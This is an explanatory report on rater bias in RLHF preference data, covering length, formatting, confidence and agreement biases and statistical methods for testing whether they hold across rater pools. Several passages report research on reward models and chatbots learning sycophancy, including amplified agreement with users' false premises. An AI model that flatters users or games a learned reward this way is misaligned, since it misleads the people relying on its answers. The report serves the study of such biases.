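# Stability of rater biases across annotator pools, instructions and time

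## What rater bias is and why its stability matters

Rater bias is a systematic skew in the judgements that developers use to train AI chatbots. Once a language model can produce fluent text, its developers usually show pairs of its answers to raters, who may be people or another AI model, and ask which answer is better. Raters tend to favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, more confident in tone or more agreeable to the user, often by more than those features deserve. How far a finding about one group of raters applies to another depends on whether these biases stay the same when the raters, their instructions, the labelling company, the interface or the year changes.

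### From a label to a policy

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two sample answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The first is ten words long: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The second takes 41 words to make the same three points in heavier language ("muscular fortification"), and adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least half an hour a day. A rater reads both and picks one. A preference label is the record of which answer a rater judged better, out of two or more answers to the same prompt.

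A label holds very little information. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that labels show which answer won but not why. A rater could choose the longer answer because the half-hour figure is useful or because a long sentence suggests effort. The winning answer also isn't necessarily right. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be correct or all of them wrong.

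*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, raters rank possible answers. Second, where several raters judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, they use the results to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their scores, so training raises the scores of answers that win and lowers the scores of answers that lose. Fourth, the developers train the chatbot, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and no rater needs to look at these answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy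 on the labels, so a bias in the labels affects the policy more directly.

If longer answers win more often than shorter ones, a model fitted to predict the labels can learn to reward length, even if raters chose those answers for other reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a collection of comparisons that underlies many public reward models. In a sample of 2,500, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers also built pairs of answers that differed mainly in formatting, and the models they tested preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases. Both figures show a preference for structured answers, but they come from different material, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much the models amplified the raters' preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward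 models still show biases, and those it studies include overconfidence and sycophancy.

### Random and systematic error

Raters also misread answers, click the wrong button and get tired. These errors mostly average out. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, with an average generally assumed to be zero. It defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably.

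Suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good, and raters choose between them at random. With a hundred labels, the long answer's share will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%, and with ten thousand, within about half a point. Now suppose raters pick the long answer 60% of the time because it is long. Its share will be somewhere near 60% with a hundred labels and very close to 60% with ten thousand, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise without removing the ten-point bias.

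In practice, disagreement among raters mixes the two kinds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that averaging recovers the truth under three conditions: raters understand the task alike, they hold settled views about it, and the interface does not distort their answers. On value-laden questions, people often have no settled view and form one on the spot. If the resulting inconsistency were pure noise, removing the most inconsistent raters would leave the averages roughly unchanged. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts would flip by chance with fewer raters, but the researchers also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which chance does not explain.

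In measurement terms, a systematic error can vary, provided that it varies predictably. Rater bias can vary in this way between pools, which are groups of raters recruited in the same way and working under the same conditions. If one pool strongly favours longer text and another favours it only weakly, the bias is systematic within each pool, and anyone who knows which pool produced a label can allow for it. Someone who mixes labels from many pools and discards their origin can't make that adjustment, and will see the variation between pools as noise, even though the mixed labels may still favour longer text overall.

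### The commonly reported biases

Four rater preferences dominate the literature. Raters tend to prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes even when the extra words add nothing. They tend to prefer headings, lists and bold type to plain prose. They trust a confident tone more than hedged wording; *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) treats this as well established and notes that confident wording inflates trust even in wrong answers. They also tend to favour answers that endorse the user's claims, opinions or work. Researchers call such endorsement sycophancy when it is undeserved. Bharadwaj and colleagues add jargon and vagueness, and Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has a disproportionate influence on the choice.

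*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these leanings in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two AI models. For each pair of answers, an AI annotator picked the one that showed more of a given trait. The researchers then computed how far those picks matched the visitors' votes beyond chance, giving more weight to traits that often differed between the two answers. On the resulting scale from −1 to 1, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10.

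These figures are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues stress, so they don't show that visitors care more about lists than about truth. An AI annotator can probably tell which of two answers is longer more reliably than which is more accurate, which would lower the figure for correctness. Features of answers are also correlated with each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Answers that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. If raters liked both length and agreement, the two preferences would partly offset each other in such a sample, and a study that measured only one of them could easily misjudge its size.

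### When a preference is a bias

A preference for a feature is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the feature adds to the answer's quality. The half-hour figure in the long exercise answer is useful to someone planning a week, so a rater who votes for it is doing the job properly. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, with the prompt and the answer's other features held fixed, the answer's true quality does not on average depend on it. Length is hard to classify under this definition because longer answers often do carry more information, so part of a preference for them is deserved.

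One way to isolate the undeserved part of a preference for a feature is to change only that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, the correlation between the exaggerated feature and the human choice was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the reward model's choices on such pairs. On this evidence, raters who pick long answers in ordinary data may partly be choosing other qualities that usually accompany length, while the reward model responds to the feature itself. However, the human sample was small, and the average hides differences between features. On formatting, human and reward model choices mostly agreed.

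Confident tone raises the same difficulty, because a hedge can be accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read messages from a partner who had been told to place a puzzle piece, and judged whether the partner had placed it correctly. Perceived correctness averaged 77.6 out of 100 for generic messages and 56.1 for hedged ones. In the tasks behind those messages, only 36% of the pieces were placed correctly, so hedging brought the ratings closer to the actual accuracy. It also produced a 27.7-point gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect placements, while generic messages produced almost none. The study measured belief rather than preference labels, but a rater who marks down every hedge when giving preference labels also discards information.

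Whether a preference for agreement is a bias depends on whether the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only where the user's claim calls for correction or resistance. They graded three sets of human labels and compared the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable with the share in which it was less agreeable. The first share was larger by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and by 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three sets. The gap also appeared where users had made valid factual claims, and in those cases it is not evidence of bias.

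Each of these cases assumes a standard of quality, and Coyne shows that the choice of standard depends on the raters' role. If raters stand in for the designers, they err when they depart from what the designers would have chosen. If they provide evidence about facts or a community's views, they err when they get those facts or views wrong. But if they are a representative sample of the public with authority to settle how the system behaves, their taste for long answers may simply be the decision, which leaves little basis for calling it excessive. A company that wants brevity and a public that enjoys detail could therefore disagree about whether the same labels are biased.

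### Three senses of "stable"

A bias can keep the same direction, rank among other biases, or size from pool to pool. Suppose two pools judge pairs of equally good answers, each pair differing in one feature. A pool with no bias would pick each answer half the time.

| Answer picked | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 70% | 60% |
| The one with lists and headings | 64% | 57% |
| The more confident one | 58% | 54% |
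| The one that agrees with the user | 54% | 52% |

Both pools favour all four features, so the biases are stable in direction. They are also stable in order of importance, with length first and agreement last in both pools. They are not stable in size, because every figure for pool B is half as far from 50% as the figure for pool A. If pool B picked formatted answers 62% of the time, the order would change but the directions would not. If it picked the longer answer only 45% of the time, the bias towards length would reverse. Equal size is the most demanding of the three kinds of stability, because pools that match in size on every feature also match in direction and order.

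Pool B's smaller figures may reflect careless rating rather than a weaker preference for length. If pool B had the same preferences as pool A but half of its labels were random clicks, the longer answer would win 60% of the time, midway between 70% and 50%. The effects in the other rows would shrink in the same proportion. Weak preferences and careless rating can therefore produce identical tables, and telling them apart requires the methods described under *How to measure whether a bias is stable*.

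In real labels, some biases keep the same direction from one set of labels to another, while others reverse. In the MultiPref dataset, where experts, non-experts and an AI model judged the same answers, Findeis and colleagues found that every group favoured verbosity, at strengths from 0.30 for one set of expert labels to 0.38 for the AI model. On moral claims that users had got wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of 23.4 points towards the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Those two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the raters alone. In this report, a bias is stable if it keeps its direction, and roughly its size, when the pool, guidelines, interface or date changes, and shifting if it does not.

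The central question is which of the known biases are stable in this sense, and under which changes. Developers can seldom keep conditions constant. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, and Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. A bias that persists across such batches gives a policy something consistent to learn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn an "agreement is good" heuristic from labels and how training can then amplify agreement with false premises. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the general argument that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" and that whatever best predicts their answers will predict the errors too. A bias that changes with each batch may act more like noise, making the reward model's scores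 less accurate without pushing the policy in a consistent direction. It would also be harder to correct, since an adjustment fitted to one pool would be too large or too small for the next. This difference between persistent and changing biases is so far only a hypothesis, which *What reward models and policies learn from stable and shifting biases* tests.

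## How to measure whether a bias is stable

A raw count, such as the longer answer winning 60% of the time, depends on how much the annotators in a pool favor length, how good the answers they saw were, and how carefully they judged them. To tell whether a bias is stable, researchers need a measure that separates these influences and means the same thing in every pool.

### The bias coefficient

The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a score, written β, and sets the chance that chatbot A's answer beats chatbot B's at

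P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each chatbot a 50% chance, and a 1-point lead gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance.

In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to this model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δf)

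Here f is a feature such as length, and Δf is answer A's value on that feature minus answer B's. Σ adds up the products γ_f Δf over all the features. The expression in brackets is the log-odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. The bias coefficient γ_f is therefore the change in log-odds when Δf increases by one unit, with the chatbots and the other measured features held fixed.

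Researchers often choose one standard deviation as the unit, so that it represents a typical difference between two answers in the data. A length coefficient of 0.4 then means that when two answers are otherwise evenly matched and one is longer by one standard deviation, raters prefer the longer one 60% of the time, which is σ(0.4).

Including the chatbot scores β helps separate bias from quality. If strong chatbots write long answers, a model without β would attribute some of the effect of their quality to length. But β captures only a chatbot's average quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make a particular answer both longer and better, in which case the length coefficient mixes bias with deserved preference. Arena, the platform's operator, gives the same warning about its later analysis of sentiment, since cheerful answers may also be better.

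The estimate of a bias also depends on which other features are in the model, because some features tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the model to votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena backed by the French government. A one-standard-deviation difference in headings went with 22.3% higher odds of winning when the model included only headings, but 9.1% higher odds when it also included bold type, lists, emoji and code blocks. If one team measured only headings in one pool and another measured all five features in a second pool, their estimates for headings could differ this much even if the raters did not.

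### Testing for a difference between pools

To compare two pools, researchers can fit one model to both sets of labels, with a coefficient of γ_f for pool A and γ_f + δ_f for pool B. If the pools share the bias, δ_f is zero. Zilinskas and colleagues used this method to compare votes cast after one turn of conversation with votes cast after several.

A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the extra terms, δ_f, are needed. The researcher fits the model once with every δ_f set to zero and once with them free, and records how probable each version makes the observed labels. The free version always fits at least as well, so the test compares the improvement in fit with what chance alone would produce.

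Whether the test detects a difference between pools depends heavily on the number of labels. For a standardised feature and fairly even contests, a coefficient estimated from n independent labels has a standard error of about 2/√n. With 100,000 labels from each pool, the test could detect a difference of 0.02 between coefficients, which changes the longer answer's share of wins by half a percentage point. With 500 labels from each, it would usually miss a difference of 0.2, such as 0.4 in one pool and 0.2 in the other.

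Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether formatting features work in combination, for example whether bold type matters more in an answer that also has headings. A likelihood-ratio test of ten such combinations together gave p < 0.001, but none was significant on its own after correction for multiple testing, and adding them to the model did not make it classify votes more accurately. With 137,113 votes, the sample was large enough for the test to detect a gain in log-likelihood of only about 0.0002 per vote.

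It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a method for testing whether a language model can replace human annotators. In one variant, the model passes only if substituting it changes the annotators' agreement by less than a set margin in either direction. For bias coefficients, a researcher might choose a margin of 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points when both options are otherwise equally likely to be chosen, and call a bias stable if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

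Under that rule, the difference of 0.02 between the large pools is statistically significant but too small to matter, because its interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.04. The difference of 0.2 between the small pools has an interval from −0.05 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with both stability and a large shift. A nonsignificant difference is therefore weak evidence of stability. Even if two estimates matched exactly, each pool would need about 3,100 labels for the interval to fit inside the margin.

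These figures assume that every label is independent. Ten raters who give 1,000 labels each provide less information about a population of raters than 10,000 people who give one each, because each rater's habits affect all of their labels. Compar:IA publishes no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not measure how much this repetition widened their intervals.

### Weaker bias or noisier rating

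Suppose researchers fit the model to three pools and obtain the following coefficients.

| Pool | Length | Correctness | Length ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of otherwise even comparisons in pool A, but only 55% in pools B and C. Correctness also has half as much effect in pool B as in pool A, as we would expect if B's raters had the same priorities but judged less carefully. Pool C's raters respond to correctness as strongly as pool A's do, so carelessness alone can't explain their weaker preference for longer answers. They give length less weight relative to correctness than pool A's raters do.

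The ambiguity arises because labels record choices and not the strength of the impressions behind them. Suppose a rater's impression of each answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a random error, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. Doubling all the weights and errors would leave every choice the same, so the labels can't determine both. The model therefore estimates each weight divided by the noise scale, which is the size of the errors. If raters in pools A and B all have weights of 0.4 and 0.8, and the noise scale is 1 in pool A and 2 in pool B, the fit produces the first two rows of the table.

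In research on consumer choice, Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that users of the multinomial logit model often overlooked this problem. The model predicts choices among several products, and with two options it takes the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry model. Swait and Louviere pointed out that its unit of preference is inversely related to the variance of the errors, which affects any comparison of coefficients from different data. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a stronger claim by some researchers, that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is a pure scale effect, in which all of a person's weights are scaled up or down together because some people choose more randomly than others. The paper develops a model that allows for variation in both tastes and scale, and applies it to ten data sets.

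To apply the same idea to rater pools, a researcher can fit a restricted model in which all of pool B's coefficients equal pool A's times a single multiplier, then check whether separate coefficients fit much better. A multiplier of 0.5 reproduces pool B's coefficients exactly. No single multiplier works for pool C, because its length coefficient is half of pool A's but its correctness coefficient is the same. The gaps between strong and weak chatbots' scores provide another check, because they also shrink when a pool is careless.

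Ratios can't rule out that pool C is noisier than pool A and also cares much more about correctness, because the coefficients would look the same. Repeated labels help, since raters with a large noise scale will often contradict themselves when they see the same pair again. Ratios are also less precise than single coefficients. With 500 labels, pool B's ratio of 0.50 would have a standard error of about 0.25, too large to distinguish it from pool C's.

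Random clicking fits the single-multiplier pattern only approximately. If half of a pool's labels are random clicks, a 70% preference shrinks by 52% in log-odds and a 54% preference shrinks by 50%. The ratio test therefore still works well for biases of ordinary size.

### The strength metric

The scores from −1 to 1 that Findeis and colleagues reported for Chatbot Arena come from a simpler measure called strength, which requires no regression. It is the product of two quantities. Relevance is the share of comparisons with a usable vote, meaning one that picks a single answer and doesn't declare a tie. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance between the human votes and the AI annotator's picks. Findeis and colleagues fix chance agreement at 50%, so kappa equals twice the rate of agreement minus one:

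strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, and 7,082 of the 10,000 comparisons were usable. Dividing 0.17 by the usable share, 0.708, gives a kappa of 0.24, which means visitors chose the more structured answer about 62% of the time when the two answers differed in structure.

The strength would also be 0.17 if all comparisons were usable and visitors chose the structured answer 58.5% of the time, or if 34% were usable and they chose it 75% of the time. Offensiveness is an extreme case in the arena data. In the 70 of 10,000 comparisons where it applied, visitors chose the more offensive answer about 87% of the time, but its strength was only 0.005. Two datasets can therefore differ in strength because the trait varies between the answers more often in one of them, even if the raters are equally biased. This is much less of a problem when two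 pools judge the same answers, because relevance can then differ only through ties and invalid votes.

The correction for chance can also change the result. MultiPref doesn't randomize the order in which it stores the two answers in each pair, and in 77% of its preference labels the preferred answer is the one stored second. When Findeis and colleagues estimated chance agreement from these positions instead of fixing it at 50%, one measurement of the preference against concise answers shrank from −0.29 to −0.06 on the same labels.

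Strength shares some weaknesses with a single coefficient. It falls when raters are careless, and because it is calculated for one trait at a time, the strength of formatting includes any appeal that comes from length. It also depends on the AI annotator. Findeis and colleagues checked the annotator's picks on 101 comparisons that two of them had labelled by hand. Where the AI annotator and the human labellers both judged a trait relevant, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. The errors on correctness inflate the ratio of length to correctness. They matter less when the same AI annotator has measured the same answers for both pools, because both ratios are then distorted in similar ways.

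### Whether pools judge the same thing

Even a careful comparison of coefficients can mislead if one pool understands the task differently. Psychometricians, who study tests and questionnaires, call the property at stake measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

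X is the recorded response, ξ is the property that the test should measure, y is a level of that property, g is the group, and F is the distribution of responses. The equation means that people or items at the same level of the property have the same distribution of responses, whatever their group. For preference labels, this requires pairs with the same true difference in quality to get the same distribution of votes in every pool.

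A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that responses depend equally strongly on the property, so the amount of noise can vary. In the table of coefficients, pools A and B roughly meet this requirement, but pools A and C do not.

Ghafouri and colleagues show how invariance can fail for the word "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can apply their own definition consistently, so high test–retest agreement doesn't rule out the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer might train personalised models if raters disagree because they hold different values, but should rewrite the question if raters have read it differently.

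Researchers test for differential item functioning to detect such failures. An item functions differently if people from two groups respond to it differently despite being at the same level of the property being measured. For length bias, a researcher could select pairs of answers that independent experts consider equally good and see how often each pool picks the longer one. Rates of 60% and 50% would be evidence of differential functioning, once the researcher had ruled out a difference in noise.

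Invariance tests compare annotator pools only with each other, so they can reveal a bias that differs between pools but can't detect one that is the same in every pool. For example, if every pool picked the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the labels would pass despite the bias towards length. To detect such a bias, researchers need a standard of quality from outside the pools.

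*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies a related method, Rasch measurement, to ratings of hate speech. The model splits each rating into the hatefulness of the comment, the difficulty of the survey question, the severity of the rater and the threshold for each response option. Severity largely cancels out of preference labels, because a harsh rater marks down both answers. Differential rater functioning, in which a rater's severity depends on some feature of the item, does not cancel out. For example, a rater who is harsh in general but lenient towards long answers will still favour longer answers in a comparison.

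Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree even when the scale is flawed. Nine language models agreed well on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the thresholds between the response options were in the wrong order, so a higher rating didn't consistently correspond to a more hateful comment.

### Splitting the variation

Researchers can also use generalizability theory to measure how much labels vary with the item, the rater and the occasion, without deciding in advance which groups to compare. In its fullest design, every rater judges every item on every occasion, and the variance of the judgements splits into seven parts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the same scheme to compare human and AI scoring of essays, with writers, tasks and raters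 as the three dimensions.

In this invented example, raters score pairs of answers from −3 (the shorter answer is much better) to 3 (the longer answer is much better). The longer and shorter answers are equally good on average, so a mean score above zero indicates a bias towards length. The scores have a variance of 1, which splits as follows.

| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
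| Item | 40% | The longer answer does better in some pairs than in others |
| Rater | 10% | Some raters favour length more than others do |
| Occasion | 2% | The whole pool favours length more on some days |
| Item × rater | 20% | Raters disagree about particular pairs |
| Item × occasion | 3% | The pool changes its mind about particular pairs |
| Rater × occasion | 5% | Individual raters' taste for length drifts |
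| Item × rater × occasion, with error | 20% | Slips and anything else unexplained |

The rater, occasion and rater × occasion rows bear most directly on stability. They make up only 17% of the variance but account for most of the uncertainty about the average bias. A decision study, which predicts the error of a planned study, shows why. It divides each variance component by the number of items, raters or occasions that the planned study averages over, then adds up the results.

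Suppose the budget allows 25,000 labels. If five raters each judge 5,000 pairs on one occasion, the standard error of the average bias is 0.22 points. If 50 raters each judge 500 pairs on one occasion, it falls to 0.15, and if the 50 raters each judge 125 pairs on each of four occasions, it falls to 0.10. Adding more pairs does little to reduce the error once most of it comes from using only five raters or a single occasion.

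*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed ratings that three people gave to emojis chosen by language models to match 290 sentences. Rater identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors, and the interaction between sentence and rater for another 22.9%, compared with 7.3% for sentence difficulty. Dropping one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases. Reaching a conventional reliability of 0.8 would require 27 raters, and with only three, even 500,000 sentences would not be enough. Preference labels might need fewer raters, because part of the variation in these ratings comes from how harshly each rater scores overall, but disagreements over particular items would remain.

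For an AI labeller, researchers can replace separate occasions with repeated runs and prompt variants, which cost little to collect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two factors, most often the choice of AI judge, usually accounted for most of the variance in such systems, while further repeats mattered much less. Repeated runs of one AI labeller are therefore a poor guide to how another would behave.

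Few datasets allow a full analysis of this kind. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. Without repeat ratings, researchers can't tell whether someone's taste has drifted or they made a mistake.

### Which comparisons deserve most trust

How researchers collect labels matters at least as much as the statistic they use. Three designs are common, listed here from strongest to weakest.

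| Design | What stays the same | What could be mistaken for a change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same items relabelled under two conditions | Prompts, answers and measured features | A difference in noise; other differences between the pools; correlated features |
| Same platform at different times | The website and, for the most part, the task | New users, prompts and chatbots, as well as the problems above |
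| Different datasets | Often very little | All of the above, plus differently defined or standardised features |

Relabelling the same items removes the largest confounders. MultiPref makes this comparison possible because each of its 10,000 comparisons has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from an AI model. The paired labels also show how much results vary within a group. When Findeis and colleagues split each human group's labels into two sets, no strength differed by more than 0.02 between the sets. But experts and non-experts may also differ in pay, age or patience, so a gap between them isn't necessarily an effect of expertise. When researchers control the condition, such as the guidelines, they can avoid this problem by assigning raters to it at random.

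Correlated features are harder to deal with, even when pools rate identical items. If answers with lists are nearly always longer, a pool that dislikes lists may appear to dislike length. Editing answers so that only one feature changes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, removes the correlation. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials for the same purpose, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical content.

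Comparisons over time on one platform are weaker because the answers change along with the raters. In the French votes, length had a much stronger association with winning among short answers (44.6% higher odds per standard deviation) than among long ones (6.3%). So if chatbots became wordier, the length coefficient could fall even if users' tastes stayed the same. Zilinskas and colleagues resampled their votes by calendar week and found that the associations with bold type and varied vocabulary stayed positive. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual weeks produced the averages, but it doesn't test for a trend. A platform could test for one by having new users relabel the same set of old pairs each month.

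Coefficients from different datasets are also hard to compare because their units can differ. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 500 words against 520 counts as a small difference (0.02) and 20 against 40 as a large one (0.33). Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference, which is 20 in both cases, and caution that their coefficients can't be compared numerically with those of Li and colleagues. Studies also control for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes another public ranking, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

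Standardising can create a false difference even when two teams use the same formula. Suppose each extra word adds 0.001 to the log-odds that a rater prefers a response, and this is true of every rater. The standardised coefficient for length will be 0.4 in a dataset where the length difference has a standard deviation of 400 words, but 0.2 where the standard deviation is 200 words. If correctness has a coefficient of 0.8 in both datasets, identical raters will look like pools A and C, and the ratio test will wrongly indicate that one group cares less about length. Reporting the effect of a fixed difference, such as 100 words, avoids this.

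A change in a bias's direction between datasets is more informative than a change in its size, because extra noise and different units can shrink or enlarge a positive coefficient but can't make it negative. Researchers can find out whether the raters caused a reversal by having both pools label the same items.

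## Changing the people who label

MultiPref offers the clearest test of whether different people share the same biases, because experts, non-experts and an AI model all judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. If one group favours long answers more than another does, differences in the prompts or answers can't be the reason.

### Experts, non-experts and an AI model

Findeis and colleagues split each human group into two sets and measured 40 traits in each group's labels. The AI model was GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the strengths of the five traits that varied most between sets. A positive figure means raters tended to pick the answer with more of the trait.

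| Trait | Experts 1 | Experts 2 | Non-experts 1 | Non-experts 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

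Every group is biased in the same direction on every trait, and the four positive traits come in the same order in every column, but the sizes differ. The experts' figures for verbosity are 0.05 to 0.07 below the non-experts'. That is much more than the 0.02 by which two sets from the same group can differ, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The gap makes a modest difference to choices. If one answer was more verbose than the other in 80% of pairs, for example, experts would have picked the more verbose one about 69% of the time and non-experts about 73%.

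The other 35 traits, which include factual correctness, confident statements and agreement with the user, varied in strength by at most 0.06 between sets. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a trait that rarely differs between the two answers being compared has a strength near zero in every group, whatever the raters think of it.

### Why experts' biases look weaker

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, and that the AI model may follow simpler ones still. Someone who usually picks the fuller, tidier answer is easy to predict from length and layout. But experts could also be harder to predict because they consider things the 40 traits don't cover, such as whether a piece of code would run, or because they are less consistent.

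The experts' average strengths are 84% of the non-experts' for verbosity, conciseness and formal language, 88% for structured formatting and 94% for bold and italics. Allowing for rounding, these ratios are close to equal, which is weak evidence of a larger noise scale, since that would shrink all the experts' strengths by the same factor.

Attention to substance would produce the same pattern. Suppose an expert always picks the answer with working code, whether it is longer or shorter. If we measure only style, those choices will look random. Having several experts label the same pair would help distinguish attention to substance from carelessness, because experts who judge substance should agree with each other more often than careless ones.

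A good measure of correctness would also help, because correctness should have a higher strength in experts' labels than in non-experts' if experts care more about substance. Findeis and colleagues included factual correctness among their traits, but their AI annotator matched human judgements of it only 64% of the time. If its mistakes are random, measured strengths for correctness shrink to about 28% of their true size (2 × 0.64 − 1), so a real gap of 0.10 between experts and non-experts would appear as 0.03. The experts in MultiPref may therefore weigh content more heavily than the measured traits show.

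GPT-4-Turbo favours verbosity almost exactly as much as the non-experts do, but its preference is about a quarter stronger for bold and italics and about a third stronger for formal language. If its labels simply reflected the non-experts' preferences with less noise, all the figures would be higher by a similar proportion, so the model seems to weight the traits somewhat differently.

### When some of the answers are wrong

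Researchers can more easily tell attention to substance from inconsistency if they know which answers are good. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write different versions of answers to 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some deliberately included minor or major factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each had a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

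A group of 377 American crowdworkers judged the resulting 5,280 comparisons, as did GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty experts judged 200 of them, with the same instructions as the crowdworkers. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were experts in English more than in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a contest, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table below uses the published ratings to compare how much each group rewarded length and correctness. The advantage of length is the average over the six kinds of answer, and the advantage of correctness is the average over long and short answers.

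| Raters | Advantage of long over short | Advantage of correct over major errors | Length ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 93 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Experts | 154 | 234 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 316 | 504 | 0.6 |
| Claude-1 | 259 | 306 | 0.8 |

All four groups preferred the longer answers. Wu and Aji conclude that GPT-4 was the most biased towards length and the experts the least, based on how often each favoured the longer answer. The crowdworkers' ratings show the smallest advantage for length, but their ratings are close together on everything, which suggests noisy labels rather than a weaker bias. Relative to correctness, length mattered almost three times as much to the crowdworkers as to the experts.

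Crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, by 1025 to 970. Experts rated the short correct answers well ahead, by 1029 to 892, and so did both AI models. A larger noise scale would have brought these ratings closer together but not reversed their order, so these results, unlike the MultiPref figures, suggest that crowdworkers and experts had different priorities.

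The expert figures are imprecise, however. Each version of an answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so a rating could easily be off by 50 points. The AI models' prompt also asked them to consider the level of detail, which may partly explain why they favored longer answers so strongly.

Despite the shared preference for length, the groups hardly agreed on individual comparisons. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts and 0.09 between experts and GPT-4, compared with 0.51 between the two AI models. Low agreement between two pools is therefore not evidence that their biases differ, since they can disagree about most pairs for many unrelated reasons and still have the same preference on average.

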